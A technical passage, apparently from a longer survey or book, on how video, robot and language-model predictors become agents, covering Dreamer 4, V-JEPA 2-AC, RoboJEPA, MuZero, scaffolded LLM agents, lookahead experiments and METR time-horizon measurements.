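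Dreamer 4, which plays the video game Minecraft, is one of the cleanest examples so far of a predictor turned into an agent. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it only on recordings of people playing, so it had no contact with the game until it was tested. The recordings include 2,541 hours of video, the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as mining a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. They first have to make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and use that to mine iron for an iron pickaxe.

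Training has three phases.

1. *Video prediction.* One network compresses each frame into a set of numbers. A transformer then learns to predict the next frame's numbers from earlier frames and the player's actions. The result is a world model without an objective.
2. *Policy and reward heads.* The developers add an input that names one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and two small output networks called heads. The policy head learns to predict the player's next actions, and the reward head learns to predict when the player completes the task. The transformer continues to train on video. Carrying out the policy head's predictions is *behaviour cloning*, which means imitating the recorded players.
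3. *Reinforcement learning in imagination.* The developers freeze the transformer. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy head picks an action, the transformer predicts the next frame, the policy head picks again, and so on. The reward head scores the imagined sequence, and a new value head estimates the rewards that would follow after it ends. Training makes an action more likely if things went better than the value head predicted, and less likely if they went worse. A penalty keeps the policy close to the cloned one.

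The last phase changes only the policy and value heads, which are tiny compared with the 1.6-billion-parameter transformer. Training the transformer as well improved results slightly more but took more compute.

Hafner and colleagues compared the finished agent with several cloned policies, each over 1,000 games of an hour.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Minutes to iron pickaxe |
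|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% | 29.1 |
| Cloning on top of Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% | 31.1 |
| Cloning on top of the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% | 17.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with imagination training | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% | 13.3 |

Learning to predict video improved the agent more than practising in imagination did. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6 to 16.9 percent before any reinforcement learning. This comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the policy cloned from scratch trained only on clips that show one of the tasks being completed, while the world model trained on all the video. Imagination training then raised the rate to 29 percent without new data, and helped most with the hardest items. The agent obtained seven diamonds and the cloned policy obtained none. That difference is unlikely to be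 luck, but seven diamonds are too few to measure the success rate well.

The agent also depends on a plan that people wrote. The value head discounts rewards by 0.3 percent per step, and the game runs at 20 steps a second, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3 percent of an immediate one. A diamond 20 minutes away therefore adds almost nothing to the estimated value of chopping wood. During the test, the developers give the agent a fixed list of 25 subtasks, starting with "mine 10 logs" and ending with "mine diamond". The agent has to work out how to do each subtask, but it doesn't have to discover that diamonds require iron.

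Robot developers have since adopted the same approach. *Imagine-RL* (2026) freezes even more of the system. It trains only a small network that chooses the random noise from which a frozen robot policy generates actions. A world model, also frozen, predicts the consequences of those actions, and these predictions guide the small network's training.

### Why the predictions must not depend on the task

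The task input in the second phase could easily ruin the world model. Half of the clips in that phase show a player completing one of the tasks. If the video predictions could depend on the task, the transformer might learn that iron appears whenever the task is to mine iron, whatever the player does. A policy could then earn the reward in imagination by standing still.

Hafner and colleagues call this problem *causal confusion*. It is a form of the confounding that misled the forecaster of the expert trader. They prevent it by letting information flow from the video to the heads but not back, so the task can change the imagined future only by changing the policy's actions.

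The developers also exclude clips selected for success from the video predictor's training in this phase, because conditioning on success would make its forecasts too optimistic. The policy head learns to imitate only the successful clips. The objective therefore determines the policy's training data but, by design, does not influence the predictor.

These precautions don't remove confounding from the players' knowledge. The transformer's predictions use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, while players can remember the whole game. A player who turns left may be going back to a cave they saw a minute earlier, and the model could learn from such clips that turning left makes caves appear.

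A direct test is to let people play inside the world model and do things the original players didn't do. Hafner and colleagues chose 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. A player could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4's model, but only 5 in the large version of Oasis, the best of the earlier models they tried. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in large structures the player never built. People who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, so this would be a reasonable forecast of a recording, but a world model should show a wall only if the player's actions build one.

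### How much action data a video predictor needs

Video is plentiful, but most of it has no record of anyone's actions. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video while providing the actions for only part of it. They scored the predictions with PSNR, which measures the error in individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure in the images. They put the scores on a scale from 0 percent, for a model trained without actions, to 100 percent, for a model trained with all of them.

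| Video with action labels | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (0.4% of the total) | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours (4%) | 85% | 100% |
| Only the game's ordinary landscape, tested in its two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the last row. The model predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two Minecraft worlds that look very different from the game's ordinary landscape, even though its training video from those worlds had no action labels. A world model can therefore learn most of what it needs from passive video, and a small share of video labelled with actions is enough to connect what it has learned to the controls.

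These figures measure image quality, which may differ from usefulness for control, as work on objective mismatch found. The agent that mined diamonds had action labels for all of its video. Minecraft is also a favourable case because each key does nearly the same thing everywhere, whereas the effect of a robot's motor command can vary considerably with what the robot is holding.

### Planning with little robot data

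Meta tested the same idea on real robots with V-JEPA 2-AC. As *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes, its developers first trained a video model with a billion parameters on 22 million videos and images, few of which involved robots. They then froze the part that turns images into latents and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor to model how a robot's actions change those latents. For this second stage, they used under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely, which included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels.

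The robot's actions are chosen by a planner, without a policy head or reinforcement learning. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions that minimize the distance between the photograph's latents and the predicted ones. At each step, it draws 800 random actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, keeps the ones that end closest to the photograph, and draws new actions near those. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the resulting action and the planner starts again from a new camera image.

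Planning this way takes 16 seconds per action, or about 2 milliseconds per candidate. With Cosmos, a model that generates full video, the same planner needed about 300 milliseconds per candidate. It took 4 minutes to choose an action even with a tenth as many candidates, and never completed a pick-and-place task. A world model that predicts a compact summary can therefore be much easier to plan with than one that predicts every pixel.

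In two laboratories that don't appear in its training data, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent, although it was trained on far more robot data. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts. When the whole task was to grasp the box, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in only 25 percent of attempts, so success seems to depend heavily on the setup.

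People again supplied part of the plan. For picking and placing, they gave the robot two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and a schedule for switching between them, so the robot never had to plan more than one action ahead. The developers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate photographs and gave the planner only one photograph, of the final state. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 6,692 hours of robot data with actions, about a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. For reference, the paper also tested two policies that imitate recorded actions and take instructions in words.

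| Success on a real robot arm | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST (imitation) | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ (imitation) | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the two kinds of system aren't directly comparable, because their goals and training differ. Still, the pattern makes sense. Most recordings made with this type of robot show picking and placing, which the imitators do best. They fail at lifting, possibly because the recorded instructions rarely use the word "lift". The planner relies on what actions do rather than on what people usually did, so it isn't limited to common tasks. But it has to find the whole sequence of actions by itself, which is still hard when the sequence is long.

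In RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues measured prediction error over nine steps in models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The error fell predictably as they used more computation for training, and success at simple reaching tasks rose. This doesn't contradict Cheung and He's result, which covers only one-step errors in one small model.

On a harder task, reaching around an obstacle, larger models at first had no clear advantage over smaller ones, which often did better. During training, the models had continued from their own predictions for only two steps. After Zholus and colleagues increased this to ten steps in the final part of training, success rose steadily with computation. They also raised the image resolution at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. If the longer predictions were responsible, a developer can train the predictor without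 knowing the goal but still needs to know roughly how far ahead the planner will look.

Some abilities appeared only at large scale. In simulation, no model trained with fewer than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations could push an object towards a target, even though any movement in the right direction counted as success. A planner can't use an action whose effect the model doesn't predict, so the same search procedure worked for pushing only with a large model.

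### MuZero: a predictor that never stood alone

MuZero, by contrast, was not designed to separate prediction from control. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that it matched the superhuman board-game play of an earlier program, AlphaZero, even though it planned with a learned model and AlphaZero planned with the actual rules. The model predicts only the immediate reward, the value of a position (for example, who will win) and the policy (which move to play). It doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like.

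In MuZero, the training data and the training targets both depend on the planner. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 50 percent, but a search through imagined continuations finds that the move leads to good positions. The search may then spend 80 percent of its effort on that move. MuZero then trains the network to predict 80 percent, and the next search starts from this better guess. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) explains that MuZero also uses this search to choose its moves while collecting data. The model therefore learns about the positions that its own planner reaches, and it learns whatever helps to predict that planner's results.

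The resulting model is hard to use for anything else. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model generalises poorly to policies that differ from MuZero's own, which limits how much extra planning can improve its play. The network's policy predictions partly compensate, because they steer the search towards moves for which the model is accurate. A planner without this guidance would be more likely to exploit the model's mistakes.

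MuZero is poor evidence about how easily a forecaster becomes an agent, because it never had a separate forecaster to convert. It does show that engineers can build a very strong agent without one. But as with other models trained for value equivalence, a new objective may require retraining the predictor, whereas Dreamer 4 uses a single video model for 20 tasks.

### Writing a policy from source code

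A learned world model is always somewhat wrong, but a computer game or simulator already has an exact one in its source code. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave such code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the language model GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the code, wrote a program to serve as the policy, and could then test and revise the program for up to 1,600 episodes per task. The finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as conventional reinforcement learning agents.

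These programs consist of readable rules. In one StarCraft battle, for instance, a long-range unit retreats if an enemy that can only fight at close range comes within 2.8 map units, and otherwise attacks.

The programs beat the standard model-free method, which learns a policy without a world model, in 15 of 16 online tasks. They also needed much less interaction. The table shows how many steps each method took to reach a fixed level of performance.

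| Task | Coding agent | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key and unlock a door) | 1,789 | 400,000 (DreamerV3) |
| Three agents spreading out to cover targets | 2,500 | 166,667 (SeqWM) |
| LunarLander without wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 (DreamerV3) |
| BipedalWalker | 529,773 | 633,333 (PPO) |

In the second task, the final check takes 100 episodes of 25 steps each, or 2,500 steps. The agent's first program must therefore have passed, and all the interaction went into checking it. The 1,789 steps for DoorKey also include a 100-episode check, so the agent can have done very little trial and error there too.

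For the walking robot, by contrast, the source code gives the exact laws of motion but not a gait, and the coding agent needed only 16 percent fewer steps than PPO, a model-free method. This is a mild version of the problem with the electronic lock. DreamerV3, an earlier agent in the Dreamer series that also learns in imagination, achieved better final results than the coding agent on both walking tasks.

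Precise continuous control was also the main weakness in a second set of experiments, in which the coding agent worked from recorded data and could not interact with the environment. It did very well in mazes and in a simulated kitchen. On nine locomotion datasets it scored 59.9 on average, against 80.6 for the best conventional method, and on six tasks with a robotic hand it scored 17.4 against 34.8. The experimenters had forbidden it to train neural networks, which may explain some of the gap. If it had been allowed to train them and to run the simulator, the agent could have used reinforcement learning.

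The source code contains the reward rule and the laws of the environment, so the agent received two of the things that a forecaster lacks. More importantly, Codex, which did the conversion, was already an agent that could explore files, plan, run tests and correct its mistakes. The experiment therefore measures how easily an existing agent can turn a world model into a policy, and it provides little evidence about how far a pure forecaster is from being an agent.

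A comparison within the paper supports this reading. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the source code and provided only task descriptions, the coding agent still beat the model-free methods in the same 15 tasks. Access to the code improved the average score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. These are popular public benchmarks, so GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included much of the code. The code mattered more in the simulated kitchen when few recordings showed every task completed. Access to it then raised the share of attempts that completed all four tasks from 3 to 92 percent.

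The comparison of steps also leaves out the compute used by the coding agent. A simulator can run a million steps with little compute, so a few hours of work by a large language model could well use more than it saves. Saving steps would matter most for physical systems, but those rarely come with accurate source code.

### What each system needed

| System | Action data | Reward data | Further training | Online interaction while learning | Result |
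|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of human play | Event log of the same games | Policy and reward heads, then reinforcement learning in imagination | None | Iron pickaxe in 29% of games, diamond in 0.7% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Under 62 hours of robot video | None (goal photographs) | New predictor on a frozen image encoder | None | Pick and place: 80% with a cup, 65% with a box, using intermediate photographs |
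| RoboJEPA | 6,692 hours of robot data | None (one goal photograph) | New predictor on a frozen image encoder | None | Pick and place: 27% |
| MuZero | Its own games | Scores and wins | Model, value and policy trained together | All of its training data | Superhuman at Go, chess and shogi |
| Coding agent of Zhang and colleagues | None (source code) | Reward rule in the source code | None, because the agent writes a program | 1,221 to 529,773 steps per task | Better than model-free methods in 15 of 16 tasks |

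In the rows without online interaction, people had already done the exploring, which helps make the step from predictor to agent look small. Dreamer 4 needed two small heads and some training inside its world model, and the robot planners needed a search procedure and a photograph of the goal. The Minecraft players knew that stone pickaxes can mine iron, and their recordings show this. The people who controlled the robot arms moved them towards objects and closed the grippers around them, which random movements would rarely have done.

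Agents that explored Minecraft for themselves needed a lot of play to learn. Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds without any human data, but it took 1,400 hours of play, or 58 days. Its version of the task was also easier, with a direct readout of its inventory and single commands for crafting. An agent from OpenAI used the full mouse and keyboard controls and began by imitating people, but it still needed 194,000 hours of its own play, or about 22 years. These agents differ in many other ways, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much play exploration requires.

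In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reading the source code replaced some of the probing. One task is to find a goal in a building with four rooms. In the code, each inner wall has exactly one opening, so a program that has seen the opening can infer the rest of the wall. This program needed an average of 28.4 actions per episode, while programs written without the source code needed 34.4. The agent could learn the rules from the code, but the program still had to find out where it was in each new building.

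The robot planners that use V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA don't choose actions to gain information. Each model predicts a single future for each sequence of actions, and the planner treats that prediction as certain (certainty equivalence), so it assigns no value to what the robot would learn from an action. This does little harm in the tests because the cameras usually show everything that matters.

Dreamer 4's model can generate different futures from the same starting point, so in principle its policy can learn in imagination to look for things it can't yet see. But the model is frozen during this practice, so practice can't reveal the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain action yields iron, the imagined games will repeat the error, whereas trying the action in the real game could expose it. The penalty that keeps Dreamer 4's policy close to the behavior of human players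 limits the harm, because the model is most reliable in situations like those the players recorded.

This restriction also limits how far the policy can improve. In their survey of video world models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain that prediction errors compound along the trajectories a policy chooses, and that a fixed simulator can fail in states that the policy visits only after it has changed. They describe World-VLA-Loop, a system that alternates between improving a robot's policy inside a world model and retraining the world model on recordings of what the new policy does.

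## Language models placed in an agent scaffold

RoboJEPA's planner needs a goal photograph and a search through many candidate movements. A language model needs less machinery to act. A developer writes a program, called a *scaffold*, that sends the model text and carries out what it writes back. For example, if a user asks an agent in a text-based household game to put a clean mug on the desk, the scaffold repeats this exchange in a short loop.

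1. It writes a prompt that contains the goal, the available actions, and a record of what the agent has done and seen so far.
2. The model continues the text, often with some reasoning first, and ends with an action such as "open cupboard 2".
3. The scaffold checks that the action is allowed and carries it out.
4. It adds the result to the record and starts again, unless the model has declared the task finished or the steps have run out.

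The parts of an agent are all here, but most of them share one network.

| Part | In a scaffolded language model |
|---|---|
| Action interface | The tools, and the code that runs them |
| Memory | The record, which the scaffold may shorten |
| Estimator | The model, each time it reads the record |
| Policy | The model, when it writes the next action |
| World model | Implicit in the model, unless the scaffold asks it to predict outcomes |
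| Planner | None in the basic loop |
| Objective | The user's request, in words |

The record includes the agent's own actions, which the estimator needs, as the boat's Kalman filter did. But the scaffold often drops part of the record to save space. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for desktop software that sees all its earlier actions but at most five recent screenshots. The theorem that a belief state is sufficient assumes a controller with a full memory, so it doesn't cover such an agent.

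*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that small changes in how the scaffold formats prompts can change the agent's behaviour considerably. A model may therefore seem incapable of a task until someone fixes the scaffold, so it is hard to judge what an agent could do from its model alone.

### Imagining outcomes before acting

In the basic loop, the model writes an action that seems a likely continuation, so it is predicting an actor, as described earlier. A lookahead scaffold adds an explicit planner. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, a scaffold of this kind for browsing websites. The model proposes several actions and describes what each would lead to. The scaffold then prompts the model to score how promising each imagined result is, and carries out the action with the highest score. One language model can thus serve as the policy,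 the world model and the estimator of the cost-to-go.

The alternative is to try actions on the real site and go back if they fail, but many actions on a website can't be undone. WebDreamer was competitive with this kind of search and four to five times as efficient. The world model can also be a separate part. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3.1 million synthetic examples of web interaction, worked about as well in this role as the much larger GPT-4o.

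*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that WebDreamer raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent on one benchmark from 26 to 37 percent. The agent with lookahead also chooses among several candidates, and its scorer reads more text about each one. The gain therefore may not be due only to the language model's ability to predict websites well enough to plan with.

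### A placebo test for imagined outcomes

To separate these effects, Chen and Chen kept the planner fixed and changed only the note that the scorer reads about each action. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves household objects. Given the location of everything in the game, a conventional planning program can compute the shortest solution from any position, so every choice can be graded exactly.

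The study uses 1,590 decisions. Each offers four actions, one of which is impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent has already left. The model rates each action from 1 to 9, and the highest-rated action counts as its choice. Choosing at random would be right about 26 percent of the time. The table shows each model's accuracy without notes and the change in percentage points from each kind of note.

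| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Its simulations, swapped between actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True outcome, hiding any objects it reveals | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
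| True outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The scorer uses the notes, because it performs worse with swapped notes and better with true ones. But a simulation by the same model does not improve its performance.

Whether an action is possible matters most. In one decision, the Llama model's agent is standing at a garbage can that contains the CD it needs. Without notes, the model correctly rates taking the CD highest, at 7.34, and rates going to the garbage can at 6.82. When the model simulates going to the garbage can, it describes arriving there and finding the CD. That note raises the action's rating to 7.47, so the agent chooses to go where it already is. The game would actually have responded "Nothing happens", and with that note the rating falls to 5.04.

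The Llama model described 86 percent of impossible actions as successful, while the two larger models did so for about a quarter. But the impossible actions that the larger models identified were mostly ones their scorers had already ranked last, so the simulation gave the scorer little new information. Simulations from a better model did help, raising the Llama model's accuracy by 5 points when it was given the Qwen model's notes.

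The gain of 8 to 11 points from true outcomes overstates what a better world model could add. In the 572 decisions where the best action is to look somewhere new, the true outcome raises accuracy by 18 to 21 points because it reveals what is inside an unopened cupboard. Even a perfect forecaster with the agent's information could only assign probabilities to the cupboard's contents. The gain from the note that hides the objects is closer to the most a better world model could add, and it is less than 3 points for the two larger models.

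### Why the same notes help over a whole game

Chen and Chen then let the two larger models play 134 full games of up to 40 steps each. The models now proposed their own actions, and the notes had a very different effect.

| Method | Qwen, games won | Qwen, moves that return to a place already visited | Gemma, games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 74.6% | 51% | 77.6% |
| Rating actions without notes | 81.3% | 39% | 70.9% |
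| Note on the action's purpose | 86.6% | 31% | 73.9% |
| Note recalling what the agent last saw there | 87.3% | 29% | 72.4% |
| Own simulations, swapped | 76.1% | 40% | – |
| Own simulation | 90.3% | 32% | 76.9% |
| True outcome | 88.8% | 35% | 77.6% |

The Qwen model won 121 games with its own simulations as notes and 109 without notes. Its simulations were no better than before. When the agent followed a simulation that placed the missing object somewhere new, the object was there only 32 percent of the time. Notes that only repeated what the agent last saw at a place, without predicting anything, recovered 6 points of the 9-point gain.

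Chen and Chen's explanation is that an action such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't mention that shelf 3 was empty ten steps ago. To rate the action correctly, the model has to find that fact in a long record. A simulation of going to shelf 3 repeats the fact next to the action. In control terms, the note helps mainly as part of the estimator, by putting the relevant part of the belief state where the model chooses its action. Even wrong guesses about new places help somewhat, since without notes, a first visit to a place reveals the object only 16 percent of the time.

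These notes could help little on the single decisions, because half of those decisions come from the first three steps of a game, when the record is short. The decisions also come from the path of a nearly optimal player with some random moves mixed in, so the agent had rarely wandered and lost track of where it had been. The recall note that added 6 points over full games changed the Qwen model's accuracy on single decisions by −0.1.

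The evidence for this account comes mostly from one model. For Gemma, the recall note recovered only 1.5 of 6 points, which could be chance. Gemma's full lookahead system also did no better than its basic loop, because rating actions without notes lowered performance and the simulations only made up for that loss. Each figure comes from a single run of the 134 games, and the gap between the Qwen model's own simulations and the recall note is only four games.

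### Giving the agent a better simulator

If a model's own simulations carry little new information, a developer could give the agent an accurate simulator as a tool. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that can read images. In four tasks (crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban), the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. The agent could try an action in the copy before taking it for real, but each trial used up a step.

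| Model | Tasks in which it called the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
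| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Only the two GPT-5 models gained, and only slightly. Requiring every model to simulate before acting made the average results even worse. Qian and colleagues also report that some models called a simulator less than 1 percent of the time. But that figure is for questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator of uneven quality, so rarely calling it may have been sensible.

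The agents' mistakes were mostly in how they used the simulator. They often used it to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives, or kept replanning without making progress. Tasks with more simulator calls had lower success rates, although harder tasks would also lead to more calls and more failures. The scaffold may have contributed to the mistakes by putting real and simulated results in the same record, which left the agent to tell them apart.

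GPT-5 did best on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent. The reported percentages imply 64 games, so it won about eight more. It called the simulator in only 13 of the games. This could mean that stronger models call the simulator when it helps, but a difference of eight games is weak evidence.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a similar test with newer Qwen models, on 360 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. For each candidate action, they saved the computer's state, carried out the action, took a screenshot and restored the state. A judge model then used the screenshots to choose between the candidates. When the agent also had a step-by-step tutorial for the task, the screenshots made no significant difference. Without a tutorial, looking one real step ahead barely changed the success rate, and looking two steps ahead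 raised it by 3 to 4 points. The effect of their version of WebDreamer, which uses imagined outcomes, ranged from none to a loss of almost 4 points.

An analysis of 2,116 failed attempts suggests why. The most common failure was that the agent wrongly concluded it had finished the task, and the second most common was that the judge couldn't tell which future was closer to completion. (Another language model classified the failures, so the categories are approximate.) A planner that looks only one to three steps ahead needs a good estimate of the cost-to-go from wherever those steps lead. These agents already had a perfect world model over that distance, so more accurate prediction couldn't fix their poor cost-to-go estimates.

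The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) argues the opposite, that the accuracy of the world model limits what lookahead can achieve. Both positions can be right for different agents. In Chen and Chen's test, correcting only the Llama model's frequent errors about which actions were possible raised its accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with little more than 2 for the larger models. Once a model predicts the basics well, how well it judges the predicted results matters more.

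The world model's accuracy should also matter more when the environment is unfamiliar. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the world model as a program, based on recorded play of an old video game. A second language model then plans by comparing the program's predictions for each action. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game with many hidden rules, the program predicted the exact position of the player's character after 49 percent of the chosen actions, compared with 0.3 percent for an earlier method. The agent reached five of eight subgoals. But people wrote the subgoals, and whenever the agent got stuck, the scaffold returned the game to the last one reached, a reset that few real environments allow.

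Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Chen and Chen tested a frontier model. GPT-6 Astra used an exact world model very well when given its source code and allowed to write its own policy, so the weaknesses described here may be limited to particular models and interfaces.

### How much comes from the scaffold and how much from training

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that the scaffold and the training are independent choices. A developer can put either a pure text predictor or a model with extensive reinforcement learning into a scaffold. Nguyen and colleagues ran three models in the same scaffolds, which allows a rough comparison of the two. These are the success rates on desktop tasks with up to 50 steps.

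| Scaffold | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 34.5% | 44.9% | 65.7% |
| With a judge that picks from three actions | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% |
| With a tutorial | 45.6% | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| With a judge and tutorials for both | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |

In the basic loop, replacing the 32-billion-parameter model with a newer, smaller one added 21 points. The best scaffold added about 12 points for the two older models and 5 for the newest. The judge made little difference without tutorials. On everyday software, then, better training helped more than a better scaffold, and the scaffold added less to the better-trained model.

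Scientific software gave a different result. There the newest model succeeded in 29 percent of tasks with the basic loop and 48 percent with a judge and tutorials. Tutorials supply knowledge that the model lacks, and few people write about these programs online. (For these tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the tutorials after searching the web.)

A scaffold can't make up for a predictor that is too weak. In Chen and Chen's tests of single decisions, the Llama model picked the best of four actions 68 percent of the time, far better than chance. But it won only 9 of 274 full games within 16 steps. The larger Qwen model, in a similar scaffold, won about two-thirds of its games within 15 steps.

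These comparisons don't show which stage of training matters. All the models had gone through post-training, and the newest one may differ from the older ones in its text data, its reinforcement learning or both. A cleaner experiment would use the same scaffold to run a base model, a version of it trained only to follow instructions, and a version trained with reinforcement learning. If the base model did nearly as well as the other two, the step from forecaster to agent would be small. If it failed, much of the agent's ability would come from training on its own actions.

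Measurements of the length of tasks that agents can finish give some indirect evidence. The evaluation group METR summarises this as the *50 percent time horizon*, the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI has a 50 percent chance of completing (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By November, when METR updated its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

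The trend is better established than any single figure. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks that long. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

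Progress is uneven across tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where nobody can score the result quickly.

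This pattern fits the view that training on actions contributes a lot. Internet text contains plenty of judgement as well as code, so we might expect a good text predictor alone to improve at both. The evidence is only suggestive, because judgement tasks could be harder for other reasons.

### Do language models probe?

The simplest test of dual control is a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses it to test exploration in language models. Among other things, the paper measures the share of runs in which the agent never plays the best machine in the second half.

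That measure detects a failure that average winnings can obscure. Suppose one machine pays out 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. An agent tries each once, then always plays whichever has the better average. There is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better machine doesn't pay out on its first try and the worse one does. The better machine's average is then zero and the other's stays above zero, so the agent never goes back to the better machine, however long it plays. The agent may look competent in the other runs.

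A scaffold can add exploration from outside the model. For example, it can raise the *temperature*, which makes the model's choices more random. *DORA Explorer* compares its own method with several fixed temperatures and one that falls over time. The method requires no retraining and moves the agent on a schedule from exploring to using what it has found. Added randomness may be enough for a few slot machines, as random pushes were for the boat, but an agent in the corridor of thirty doors would have to plan its exploration.

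The household games show how well models search an unfamiliar place without such help. In the basic loop, 51 percent of the Qwen model's moves returned to a place it had already visited. Some returns are necessary, such as to bring an object to the desk, and even the agent that saw true outcomes had a rate of 35 percent. But the Qwen model's higher rate suggests that it often rechecked places where it had nothing left to learn. The recall note reduced its rate to 29 percent, so at least part of the problem was failing to keep track of what it already knew.

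Simulating an outcome doesn't replace observing it. In the 572 decisions where the best action was to explore, the models' simulations changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.1 points. This type of planner also simulates only one result for each action, so it has no direct way to value the information an action would provide. It can still explore if its simulations are optimistic. The Qwen model's simulations placed the missing object in 24 percent of the new places it considered, and when the agent gives a high rating to a simulation with a mug in a cupboard, it opens the actual cupboard. This works when looking is easy and safe. If each look were difficult or dangerous, the agent would need realistic probabilities and a way to weigh them against the effort and risk.

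In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, an agent could use one step to get information from a simulator. Several models seldom did so, much like a certainty-equivalent controller, while Llama-4-Maverick did so in almost every task and performed worse. Good probing requires knowing when the answer could change the decision, and GPT-5's few simulator calls on the frozen lake task are the best sign of that in these results.

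### Forecasting accuracy and betting returns

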